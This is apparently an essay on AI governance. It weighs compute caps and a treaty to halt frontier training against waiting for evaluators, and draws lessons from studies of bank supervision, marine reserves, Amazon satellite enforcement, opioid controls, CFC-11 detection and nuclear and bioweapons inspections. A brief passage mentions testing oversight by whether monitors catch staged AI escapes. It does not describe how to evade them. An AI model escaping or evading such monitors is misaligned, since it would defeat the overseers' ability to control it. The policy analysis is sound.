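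One country could act more quickly by capping only its own companies. The US government already knows who its largest developers are, and those companies keep records of their training runs. According to Scher and colleagues, if the United States alone halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. That may be enough time to repair software or rebuild test environments, but Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades.

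A global halt requires an agreement that no major government has offered. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the AI race as a coordination problem in which nobody wants a superhuman machine to go rogue but everyone wants the benefits of more capable AI. In the conference version of the proposal, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still say that the political will for it does not exist.

Even a working treaty could leave the world close to the danger it was meant to prevent. Chip production would continue so that people could keep using existing models. At the speeds the draft assumes, a country with 100,000 H100s that abandoned the treaty could complete a training run a hundred times larger than the cap in about 12 days. The executive council could lengthen that time by limiting chip production, but this would also limit the uses of AI that the treaty is meant to preserve.

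### When restriction should come first

Waiting for evaluators before setting limits is most dangerous when the harm is irreversible and could arrive before they are ready. Suppose it takes three years to build a competent testing agency, and unrestricted development has a 2 per cent chance of causing a permanent catastrophe each year. A crude cap that halves the annual risk lowers the three-year risk from 5.9 to 3 per cent. If the annual risk is instead 0.02 per cent, the same cap lowers the three-year risk from 0.06 to 0.03 per cent, about a hundredth of the earlier reduction, and people give up just as many benefits.

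Nobody knows the annual risk. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and many people who think the danger is that large will accept a cap with serious faults. Someone who puts it at one in 10,000 will want to know more before accepting one. Uncertainty about the risk is a stronger reason for a cap if officials can lift the cap but can't undo the harm. It is a weaker reason if the cap would be hard to lift because companies had moved abroad or an agency had come to depend on it.

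The case for a cap also depends on the danger coming from what the cap counts. If dangerous abilities first appear in very large training runs, a cap can reduce the risk before anyone has built a test to detect them. A cap is much less useful against a small biological model, a model whose weights are already public, or a company that runs an existing model carelessly. In those cases, officials need to find out which system or user is dangerous, and a cap on new training would take up political effort without reducing the danger.

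Restricting AI before investing in evaluation also requires a limit that officials can enforce with their current staff. A temporary cap on a dozen known developers is far easier to enforce than a worldwide ban that covers as few as 16 chips. If a national cap mainly moved training to countries with weaker safeguards, it could increase risk, and it would be better to build monitoring and seek agreement with those countries first.

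The argument for a hard cap is weak when harm is reversible and people notice it quickly, as when a model gives bad tax advice. Testers can learn from small failures, companies can correct them, and a ban on large models would forgo large benefits to prevent losses that insurers could cover.

Supporters of strict limits disagree about smaller first steps. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against measures that only keep open the option of halting later, because the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late. But Scher and colleagues describe a staged route for governments that aren't ready for the full treaty, beginning with transparency and building confidence between countries. They warn that chips will be harder to track the longer governments wait. A government that only wants to be able to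 impose a cap in a few years would therefore still need to start recording chip locations now.

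## Other sectors where the rule stayed and oversight changed

Whether to impose a limit before inspectors are in place depends partly on how much the limit achieves without them. AI offers little evidence on this because its limits are new and governments have often changed rules and oversight together. There is more evidence from older sectors, where studies of savings institutions, marine protected areas, forests and medicines cover cases where a restriction stayed in force while its oversight changed or differed from place to place. If the results also differed, oversight may be the reason.

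These studies show how much compliance with a fixed rule depends on oversight, but they mostly do not show what the rule achieves alone. A study that varies only oversight compares a restriction alone with the same restriction plus oversight. Judging whether the restriction was useful by itself also requires a case with neither, and a case with oversight alone would be needed to tell whether the two measures were complements. The four cases therefore test the premise that enforcement requires oversight capacity better than they test the conclusion that limits without that capacity do little.

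None of the researchers could assign oversight at random, as others have done with pollution inspections in India. They relied instead on an office move, the weather, the timing of state laws and, for fisheries, existing differences between places.

### Savings institutions after an office move

In 1980, savings and loan associations held about a quarter of the assets of US deposit-taking institutions and about half of the country's mortgages. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised the associations. In September 1983, the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at short notice and offered staff modest relocation packages. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned. Only two field supervisors remained, and they split the region's almost 500 institutions between them.

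Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, used the move to measure the effect of supervision. An earlier draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018), gives the detailed figures. Kandrac and Schlusche focused on federally chartered institutions, of which the region had about 170, because these faced the same capital requirements and lending limits as federally chartered ones elsewhere. Congress had loosened the lending limits in 1980 and 1982, but had done so nationwide.

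Examinations per institution fell by 28 per cent after the move, and most of the remaining examinations lasted part of a day instead of several days. The region also lost the judgement of supervisors, who assessed the quality of loans and managers and could press a board of directors to change course. Examiners checked the books for technical breaches and had no power to order corrections.

Kandrac and Schlusche found that the share of assets in risky property lending rose by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the region than elsewhere, on average, and by over 7 points more by the end of 1985. Institutions' capital averaged roughly 3.5 per cent of their assets at the time, so an institution with average capital that put an extra 7 per cent of its assets into such lending would become insolvent if it lost half of that extra amount.

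The institutions' own reports did not show this, so an official who read them and never visited would have thought the region was becoming safer. Capital ratios appeared to improve slightly, but only because the institutions counted more items such as goodwill and deferred losses as capital. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1 per cent of assets relative to institutions elsewhere.

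Early in 1986, the other regional banks lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week inspection campaign, and the extra risk-taking stopped growing. This reversal is some of the best evidence in the study, because a local trend could explain it only if the trend started when the supervisors left and stopped when others arrived. Even hurried oversight by visiting staff who knew nothing about the individual institutions beforehand had an effect.

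The estimate of failures is rougher. Kandrac and Schlusche measured how much each kind of risky asset raised the odds of failure in other regions, then applied the result to the extra risk in this one. They estimated that the loss of supervision raised the probability of failure by about 5 percentage points, where the probability elsewhere was 26 per cent. That meant about 24 additional failures, which cost the federal deposit insurer about $5.4 billion. They seem to have reached 24 by applying the 5 points to all of the region's almost 500 institutions, although their main lending estimates come from those with federal charters.

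Officials were also slower to close institutions that had effectively failed. Those that eventually closed in the region were about three times as likely as others to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year earlier.

The main alternative explanation is a fall in oil prices, which could have pushed lenders into desperate bets in Texas and Louisiana, where the economy depended on oil. But institutions in Arkansas also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, and neither state produced much oil. Commercial banks in the affected region, which had a different supervisor, showed no comparable change. Still, this was one event in one region, and anything else that affected only savings institutions there in those two years would have produced the same pattern, though it is hard to think of what that might be.

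Other banking research also mostly finds that banks take more risk when supervision is weaker. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after a US regulator closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks nearby. *Bank Supervision* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2020), a literature review, concludes that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking, but finds less agreement on what it costs. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) found that unexpectedly strict supervision reduced lending, including some that may have been worthwhile, while unexpected leniency preceded greater risk-taking. However, a 2014 study by Agarwal and colleagues, cited by Kandrac and Schlusche, found no link between how many examiners a regulator had and how lenient it was.

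### Marine protected areas

A marine protected area is a part of the sea where the law limits fishing or other activities. Gill, Mascia and colleagues (2017), in *Capacity shortfalls hinder the performance of marine protected areas globally*, collected data on how officials managed 433 of these areas and on fish populations in 218. They found that 71 per cent of the areas had a positive effect on fish. Staff and budgets best predicted the size of that effect, which was 2.9 times greater in areas with adequate staff than in areas without.

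Gill and colleagues estimated the effect of protection itself, so their results give some idea of what a restriction achieves with weak oversight. Protection had about a third as much effect in understaffed areas as in adequately staffed ones (1 ÷ 2.9 is about 34 per cent). The understaffed areas still had some staff, so protection might have less effect in areas with none. Even so, the result fits weak complements better than strong ones.

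The evidence on staffing is correlational, as NOAA, the US ocean agency, says in its summary. Success may lead to more staff, because a reef full of fish attracts divers, whose fees can pay for wardens. A well-run country may have both more wardens and less pollution. Protected areas also differ in how much fishing they forbid, and if the strictest ones get the most staff, some of the apparent benefit of staffing is due to the stricter rules.

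Adequately staffed areas could show more recovery than understaffed ones even if staffing had no effect. Suppose protection produces 50 units of recovery in remote waters and 5 in crowded ones, regardless of staffing. If 80 per cent of the adequately staffed areas are remote, but only 20 per cent of the understaffed ones are, average recovery is 41 units in the first group and 14 in the second, a ratio of 2.9. Researchers can adjust for remoteness if they measure it, but not for differences that nobody recorded.

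Whether adequate staffing causes greater recovery affects what governments should do next. Gill warned against spreading the same resources over a growing area of ocean, according to Mongabay's *Marine protected areas suffer from lack of funds, staff* (2017). If staffing is the cause, an understaffed area might yield 1 unit of recovery and an adequately staffed one 2.9. A budget that can adequately staff 10 areas would then yield 29 units, but only 20 if spread over 20 understaffed areas. If staffing merely accompanies success, protecting 10 more similar areas would double the benefit. A government that cut staff in existing areas to expand its network would be assuming that staffing doesn't cause the greater recovery.

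### Satellite alerts in the Brazilian Amazon

Brazil limited forest clearing long before it could detect most of it. Landholders in the Amazon may clear at most 20 per cent of a property, and clearing public land that has no assigned use is always illegal. By 2004 people had nonetheless cleared more than 600,000 square kilometres, almost 15 per cent of the original forest. Officials estimated informally that over 90 per cent of clearing in the previous two decades had been illegal, according to *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023).

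Until 2004, Ibama, the federal agency that enforces environmental law, relied on a telephone hotline and its own intelligence to find illegal clearing. That year Brazil's space research institute introduced DETER, a system that compares satellite images taken at different times and sends Ibama the coordinates of places where forest has disappeared. Officers can seize or destroy tractors if they arrive while people are still clearing, but months later they may find nobody to punish, and offenders pay few of the fines that Ibama issues.

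Assunção and colleagues studied 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016, using the number of fines for deforestation as a sign that officers had been there. Because officers go where people are clearing a lot of forest, a simple comparison of fines and clearing hides any effect the officers have. In that comparison, fines were almost unrelated to clearing the following year.

Cloud cover offered a way around this problem. Clouds blocked the satellite's view, so cloudier municipalities produced fewer alerts and got fewer visits from officers, regardless of how much forest was being cleared. The people clearing forest had no control over the clouds, so if clearing increased the year after a cloudy one, the shortage of officers was the likely cause. Economists call such a source of chance variation an instrument.

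The estimate is the ratio of two effects of cloud cover. A year of complete cloud cover, compared with a year of none, lowered the number of fines in a municipality by about 9.7. It raised clearing the following year by about 0.49 on a nearly logarithmic scale, where 0.01 is roughly 1 per cent. Dividing 0.49 by 9.7 gives 0.05, so enough extra enforcement to produce one more fine reduced clearing by about 5 per cent. The average municipality had about 10.5 fines a year, so 50 per cent more enforcement would mean about five more fines and about 25 per cent less clearing.

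The method works only if clouds affect clearing solely through enforcement. Rain could violate this assumption, because it comes from clouds and can also stop people burning forest or driving trucks. Assunção and colleagues therefore adjusted for rainfall and temperature. They also adjusted for cloud in the separate, more detailed images that measure each year's clearing. Next year's clouds did not predict this year's clearing. Before the alerts began, clouds also mostly had no effect on the following year's clearing, as expected if they matter only by blocking the satellite's view.

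The estimate is still imprecise. The usual measure of an instrument's strength was 10.1, barely above the customary minimum of 10. By the same arithmetic as before, the 95 per cent range for the effect of a 50 per cent increase in enforcement is a reduction in clearing of about 2 to about 50 per cent. Enforcement may also have displaced illegal clearing into neighbouring areas. An earlier working version reported that the clearing had not simply moved there, but the abstract of the published article omits that claim.

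Assunção and colleagues also simulated clearing from 2007 to 2016 under weaker enforcement. People actually cleared 69,500 square kilometres. The model gives 279,000 with enforcement at its level before the satellite alerts, and 338,000 with no enforcement. On these figures, the older methods would have prevented 59,000 square kilometres of clearing, and the improvement since 2004 prevented another 210,000. The simulation extrapolates from the effect of moderate changes in cloud cover to a complete absence of officers, so the totals are much less reliable than the direction of the effect. If the totals are even roughly right, a legal limit with weak enforcement would not have stopped most of the preventable clearing.

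Enforcement also looks cheap by this estimate. The entire budgets of Ibama and the space institute for the period came to about $6.85 billion, or $0.69 per tonne of carbon dioxide emissions avoided. Araujo, Possebom and Setti (2025) used the same chance variation in cloud cover and found that enforcement also reduced murders in the region.

### Databases of opioid prescriptions

Americans need a prescription to buy opioid painkillers legally. Some people got around this by visiting several doctors who didn't know about each other. States responded with databases of controlled-drug prescriptions, so that doctors could look up what a patient had already received. When using the databases was voluntary, only a small fraction of doctors and other providers signed up and checked them, according to *Prescription drug monitoring programs use mandates and prescription stimulant and depressant quantities*.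 Some states then made checking compulsory.

Buchmueller and Carey (2018), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, studied patients in Medicare Part D, the federal drug insurance that mainly serves older people. Prescription databases significantly reduced signs of opioid misuse where doctors had to check them, but had no effect where checking was optional. The reduction was greater where doctors had to check in a broad range of circumstances than where they had to check only if they were suspicious.

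Of the four studies, this one comes closest to finding that one measure has no effect without another. But both measures, a source of information and a duty to use it, are parts of oversight. Buchmueller and Carey did not test what the prescription requirement achieved by itself.

The main weakness of this comparison is that states chose when to require doctors to check the database. A state alarmed by overdoses might have closed disreputable pain clinics in the same year, and the database's estimated effect would then include the effect of those closures. Voluntary databases showed no effect, but that is only partly reassuring, since a state that requires checks is probably more determined to act in other ways too.

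Less misuse may not mean less harm. *Do Opioid Restrictions Reduce Opioid Poisonings?*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes an earlier version of the study as finding no statistically significant effect on opioid poisonings. Poisonings may have been too rare among these patients for a change to show up, or some people may have found opioids elsewhere. *Opioid deprescribing*, a review, cites research that links the databases to more heroin overdoses. If that link is causal, some of the shift to illegal drugs was harmful.

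Neumark and Savych, in *Effects of Opioid-Related Policies on Opioid Utilization, Nature of Medical Care*, compared a form of oversight (compulsory checks) with a new restriction (limits on the length of first prescriptions) among people injured at work. The checks contributed to a fall in opioid use. The limits had little effect on whether workers received opioids at all, but reduced use among those who did.

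A requirement to check records also needs enforcement. Minnesota requires prescribers to search its drug monitoring database before writing most opioid prescriptions, but the database's administrators have limited authority to enforce this, according to *Prescription drug monitoring program use by opioid prescribers*.

### The four studies compared

| Sector | Rule that stayed | What changed or differed | Comparison | Effect | Main threat |
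|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US savings institutions | Capital requirements and lending limits | One region lost 37 of its 48 supervision staff | That region with the rest of the country, before and after | Risky lending up by 3.5 to 5 per cent of assets; about 24 extra failures | A single event in an oil region |
| Marine protected areas | Limits on fishing | Staff and budgets | Adequately staffed areas with understaffed ones | 2.9 times the effect on fish with adequate staff | Correlation only: success may attract staff |
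| Brazilian Amazon | Limits on clearing | Officers' visits, which fell when clouds hid the ground | More and less cloudy years in the same municipality | About 25 per cent less clearing for half as much enforcement again | Clouds might affect clearing in another way; wide margin of error |
| US opioid painkillers | Prescription requirement | Whether doctors had to check a database | States with the duty and states without | Less misuse with the duty; no effect from voluntary databases | States chose when to act and may have done other things too |

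An oil bust, tropical clouds and state politics are largely unrelated, so no single mistake could explain all four results. The studies may still share a bias, because journals are more willing to publish research that finds an effect. Even allowing for that, they are good evidence that more oversight usually makes an existing limit work better, but much weaker evidence that a limit with little oversight is useless. The fisheries study suggests otherwise, while the Amazon simulation comes closest to supporting that claim.

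### What carries over to AI

The closest parallel depends on the type of AI limit. Chip controls resemble the deforestation rules in the Amazon because the forbidden activity leaves physical traces and happens at many distant sites, only a few of which officers can visit. Ibama used satellite alerts to reach the right places in time to act, and BIS could use location checks on chips in a similar way.

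Limits on who may use a model are more like prescription rules, since in both cases a private party decides whom to serve. If AI companies could look up whether another developer had already banned a customer, the American experience with doctors suggests that few would do so unless required.

Supervising an AI developer is most like supervising a bank, because in both cases an outsider has to judge whether a complicated firm is taking more risk than it admits. The savings institutions' accounts showed rising capital while their real financial position got worse. California's SB 53 relies on developers' own frameworks and summaries of risk, which could mislead in the same way if no one inspects the developers on site.

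AI also differs from these sectors, and the differences don't all support the same conclusion. Officials in the older sectors could recognise a bad loan, a bare hillside or a patient with five doctors, but an AI evaluator may be looking for an ability or a tendency that nobody has described. Extra staff would therefore probably achieve less at first than they did in the Amazon, and some of the money would be better spent on inventing tests. This difficulty strengthens the case for limits that don't depend on identifying the harm, such as a hard cap. It makes little difference to chip controls, because an inspector can recognise a chip that is in the wrong country.

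Frontier AI has far fewer regulated parties. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list includes models from 12 developers, compared with almost 500 savings institutions in one American region. Journalists, rivals and employees watch these developers, so without formal oversight the developers may obey a rule more often than a remote landholder would. That would make oversight less important for compliance and strengthen the case for acting before an inspectorate is ready. Twelve developers are also easier to inspect than hundreds of institutions. The 1986 campaign had about one visitor for every two institutions, while METR alone has six people at Anthropic.

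Having few developers to oversee also has disadvantages. A single large developer that evades a limit could account for much of the world's most advanced AI, whereas a single landholder who breaks the law clears only a tiny part of the Amazon. Each developer also has more political influence than a typical savings institution had, and an agency that depends on a dozen firms for access may hesitate to offend any of them. These points favour oversight that is independent of the developers, even if it doesn't need to be large. They apply less to chip controls, which cover many more exporters, resellers and data centres.

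Having few developers also makes it harder to learn whether oversight works. Assunção and colleagues had 5,210 yearly observations and still got a range from about 2 to about 50 per cent. Twelve developers observed for five years would provide 60. All else equal, the margin of error would be about nine times as wide, so even a large benefit would not show up in the statistics. People should therefore not conclude that AI oversight failed because a future study finds no effect, or that it succeeded because of a few good years. They will have to judge it more by direct tests, such as whether monitors catch staged escapes.

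Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found in *Supervising Failing Banks* that US supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. Bank supervisors have learned a great deal from many past failures. AI evaluators have only a short record of incidents, almost all much smaller than the disasters they most want to prevent. Investment in AI oversight may therefore take longer to reduce risk than one would expect from the banking results.

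Fast technical change makes oversight more valuable but harder to do well. Fixed rules go out of date, and people who can notice new risks partly make up for that. The savings institutions did much of their damage through types of lending that Congress had only recently allowed. Even so, after normal supervision had lapsed for about two years, outsiders still had the skills to examine them. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls about eightfold in two years. Evaluators who returned after such a gap might find that their tests no longer measured anything useful. A government that plans to restrict AI first and hire evaluators later should not assume that it can catch up in six weeks.

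The hardest difference to allow for is that AI might cause a single catastrophe. Oversight in these sectors worked largely after the first damage: officers fined one landholder and others took notice, or supervisors closed one failed institution before its losses grew. A deposit insurer could pay for 24 extra failures, and fish populations can recover. If one training run could cause irreversible harm, there may be no second offender to deter. Monitoring that detects a breach afterwards would then be worth much less than it was in the Amazon, and the estimates from these studies would overstate its value. Evaluation before and during the run would still help if it can detect the danger, and so would a limit that stops the run from starting.

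## Bans on supply: drugs, ozone-depleting gases and weapons

A government can stop a dangerous training run before it starts by keeping the developer from getting enough chips. Governments have tried to prevent other harms by cutting off a chemical, product or technology needed to cause them. The effects range from a price rise that lasted four months to a near-total end to world production of a gas.

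### Ingredients for methamphetamine

In the early 1990s, producers in the United States made much of their methamphetamine from ephedrine, a medicine sold in tablets. A federal law then required distributors of plain ephedrine products, who had been exempt, to keep records and report sales. It also let the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursor chemicals used to make the country's methamphetamine.

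Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened to the drug and its users.

| Measure | Change after the closures | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent | Close to its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Down 50 per cent | Close to their old level within 18 months |
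| Admissions for drug treatment | Down 35 per cent | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50 per cent | Close to their old level within 18 months |

Several separate kinds of record changed sharply at the same time and then gradually returned to earlier levels, so an unrelated event is an unlikely explanation. The operation also did some good while its effects lasted. If hospital admissions halved at once and then recovered in a straight line over 18 months, hospitals avoided about four and a half months' worth of ordinary admissions. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

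Producers could get round the closures by finding other suppliers and other ingredients. The first rules did not cover pseudoephedrine, a common decongestant that works as well as ephedrine. According to DEA testimony, Canada became a source after later operations cut the illegal pseudoephedrine trade inside the United States. Canada then tightened its own rules.

American states later restricted sales of cold medicines that contain these ingredients. In *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) used the laws' different start dates to estimate that they cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a law that made the medicines prescription-only and found no evidence that it affected methamphetamine prices. They concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories,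 but that production may move out of state and use is unlikely to change much. Having fewer home laboratories reduces fires and the contamination of houses, which may justify the laws, but the number of laboratories closed is a poor measure of methamphetamine use.

### From OxyContin to heroin

OxyContin is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone that releases its dose over 12 hours. Crushing the original pill released the whole dose at once, so people who misused it often snorted or injected the powder. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush and stopped supplying the old one to pharmacies. No other company could legally make the old pill, so new suppliers could not fill the gap as they had with methamphetamine precursors, but users could still switch to a different drug.

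Reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014, while heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. National figures can't show whether the new pill caused the rise, because federal and state governments also changed many other opioid policies in those years. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) therefore compares states. Before the new pill was introduced, the share of people who misused OxyContin in a given year ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen more in states like Rhode Island, where more people were looking for a replacement. Anything that affected every state equally, such as a national fall in heroin prices, would not distort this comparison.

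Until 2010, heroin deaths followed nearly the same path in states with high and low misuse, but they diverged the following year. In the simplest version of the estimate, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse led to 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013. Earlier misuse was 0.89 points higher in Rhode Island than in Illinois, which implies about two extra deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island, compared with a previous average of about one across states. Alpert and colleagues calculate that the new pill may explain as much as 80 per cent of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. That figure is less certain because it extrapolates from differences between states to the whole country.

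The main finding hardly changes if the comparison leaves out Florida, which was closing disreputable pain clinics at the time, or allows for the prescription databases that states were introducing. Earlier misuse of OxyContin predicts the rise in heroin deaths, while earlier misuse of painkillers in general does not. Other researchers objected in a review that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Heroin deaths had been rising slowly since 2007, but that doesn't explain why they suddenly rose much faster, or why they rose most where OxyContin misuse had been common.

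The new pill had no net effect on total overdose deaths, because changes in heroin deaths and in deaths from other opioids largely offset each other. Under the earlier rule for displacement, the share of misuse that moved, multiplied by its relative harm, was about one. For example, the two effects would cancel out if a quarter of the people who gave up OxyContin moved to heroin and heroin were four times as deadly. The finding of no net effect is less certain than the rise in heroin deaths, because deaths from prescription opioids had been growing faster in the high-misuse states even before 2010.

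According to the American Economic Association, Abby Alpert cautioned that the new pill might still do good later by deterring people from starting to misuse opioids. But Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the effects for longer and found that the reformulation had stimulated illegal drug markets to grow and evolve.

Cutting off supply does not always backfire like this. Between 2006 and 2014, US authorities closed doctors' practices, pharmacies and distributors that supplied opioids inappropriately. In *Supplier Enforcement and the Opioid Crisis*, Donahoe compared counties by the timing and extent of these closures and found that they caused large falls in both opioid supply and death rates. One possible reason for the difference is that corrupt clinics create new users as well as supplying existing ones, whereas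 the new pill mainly affected people who already misused opioids.

### An unexpected rise in CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, led countries to phase out production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2010. Manufacturers used one of these gases, CFC-11, mainly to make insulating foam. Countries reported almost no production of it from 2006 on. Old foam still leaked the gas, but the leaks should have shrunk as less gas remained.

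*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) compared those reports with air samples from remote stations. The concentration of CFC-11 fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then fell about half as fast. Scientists know roughly how quickly the atmosphere destroys CFC-11, so they can estimate emissions from the change in concentration. A simple model gave emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 for 2014 to 2016, an increase of about a quarter.

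Changes in air circulation could also have slowed the decline, and Montzka and colleagues estimated that they might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. Other measurements were harder to explain without new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50 per cent, as it would if factories in the north were releasing more. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall in step with other industrial gases after 2012, and the high readings came when the air had passed over eastern Asia. Old foam could be responsible only if the share of its remaining gas that leaked each year had doubled in 15 years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

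Remote stations could show that emissions had risen, but they could not locate the source precisely. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to China to detect plumes of pollution from it. They simulated how the weather carried gas from different places, then looked for the pattern of emissions that best matched the readings. Annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly around Shandong and Hebei, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Journalists and environmental campaigners had separately reported that Chinese foam makers were using the banned gas.

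Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports that the Chinese government cracked down on production after these studies and investigations. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, according to NOAA (2021), and emissions from eastern China were back at their earlier level by 2019. It is less clear how much of this fall was due to the discovery. Emissions of two related chemicals fell a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production in eastern China declined during 2017 and 2018. Montzka and colleagues published their findings in May 2018, so some producers may have stopped before then.

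The stations could detect the violation without permission to enter Chinese factories or honest reports from their owners. But detection was slow. Emissions had begun rising by about 2013, five years before the first published warning and six before researchers traced them to eastern China. By 2019 that region may have had up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 stored in foam and other products than before the rise, and much of that will leak out over the coming decades.

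Large parts of the world also have no suitable station nearby. A station should ideally be within about 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres of the source, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the atmospheric regional monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol*. A factory far from any station could make a banned gas with much less risk of being traced. Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline* reports that eastern China accounted for only about 60 per cent of the later fall in global emissions, and that the researchers could not find the source of the rest.

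The Ozone Secretariat (2026) lists sites in southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and South America as priorities for new monitoring. But in November 2025, seven years after the discovery, the treaty's members were still asking the Secretariat to evaluate possible sites, according to Ecolex's *Decision XXXVII/1* (2025). Coverage also matters for other gases, such as hydrofluorocarbons, for which official reports and atmospheric measurements disagree. Members argued over these gases at the same meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

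### Iraq's undeclared nuclear sites

Nuclear controls combine limits on supply with inspections. Exporting countries restrict sales of equipment for enriching uranium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in civilian use. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors went only to sites that a country had declared, where they checked that no material was missing. The agency could ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never done so.

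Iraq passed these inspections while running a secret weapons programme. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha but did not see the buildings where Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment. Iraq's methods included calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had developed in the 1940s and later abandoned as inefficient. Export controls were aimed mainly at newer methods rather than calutron parts. Iraq also obtained designs and components from foreign suppliers for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas.

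Iraq's defeat in war in 1991 exposed the programme, because the UN Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. A defector described the calutrons. In June, Iraqi guards refused to let inspectors into a site, and the inspectors photographed lorries carrying the calutrons away from it.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to widen inspectors' powers. Countries that adopt it must declare much more, including research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and must admit inspectors at short notice to some places where they have declared no nuclear material. Inspectors may also wipe surfaces and test the cloths for tiny particles of uranium, which are very hard to clean away completely. In 2003 such samples from Iran contained highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Iran said the particles came from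 imported equipment.

These powers depend on a country's consent. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. Syria had not adopted it when it built a facility that Israel bombed in 2007 and that the IAEA later concluded was very likely a secret reactor.

In "The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes" (2014), the physicist R. Scott Kemp questioned how much limits on supply help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. He reviewed centrifuge programmes in 20 countries and found that most had succeeded without much foreign help. Early designs needed only a small team and fairly ordinary engineering equipment. In his view, many countries that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to, so their motives and domestic skill matter more than whether they can import parts.

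One problem with this argument is that it draws on countries that went ahead with their programmes. Suppose 40 governments consider building centrifuges, 20 give up because they can't buy the parts, and 15 of the other 20 succeed. A historian who studied only the countries that went ahead would find a success rate of 75 per cent and could easily miss the 20 programmes that export controls had prevented. Controls can also expose the programmes of countries with less domestic skill. Libya bought centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and in October 2003 Western governments intercepted a shipment of parts on its way there. Two months later Libya agreed to give up its programme.

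Kemp's argument is weaker for advanced chips at present, because no small team with ordinary equipment can make them. It would be stronger if China's chip industry caught up. It already applies fairly well to algorithms, which skilled researchers can often reproduce from published papers.

### Treaties with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without an inspection body. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

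The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the laboratory but had no right to inspect it. Western governments learned much more from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

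Outside researchers could then visit the city. They worked out where the victims had been during the day and found that most were in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. Rigby and colleagues traced CFC-11 by similar reasoning, but they had stations that were already collecting data, while the researchers in Sverdlovsk had to reconstruct the evidence more than a decade later.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, finishing in 2023. They also visit commercial chemical plants. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of a site in another member country, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

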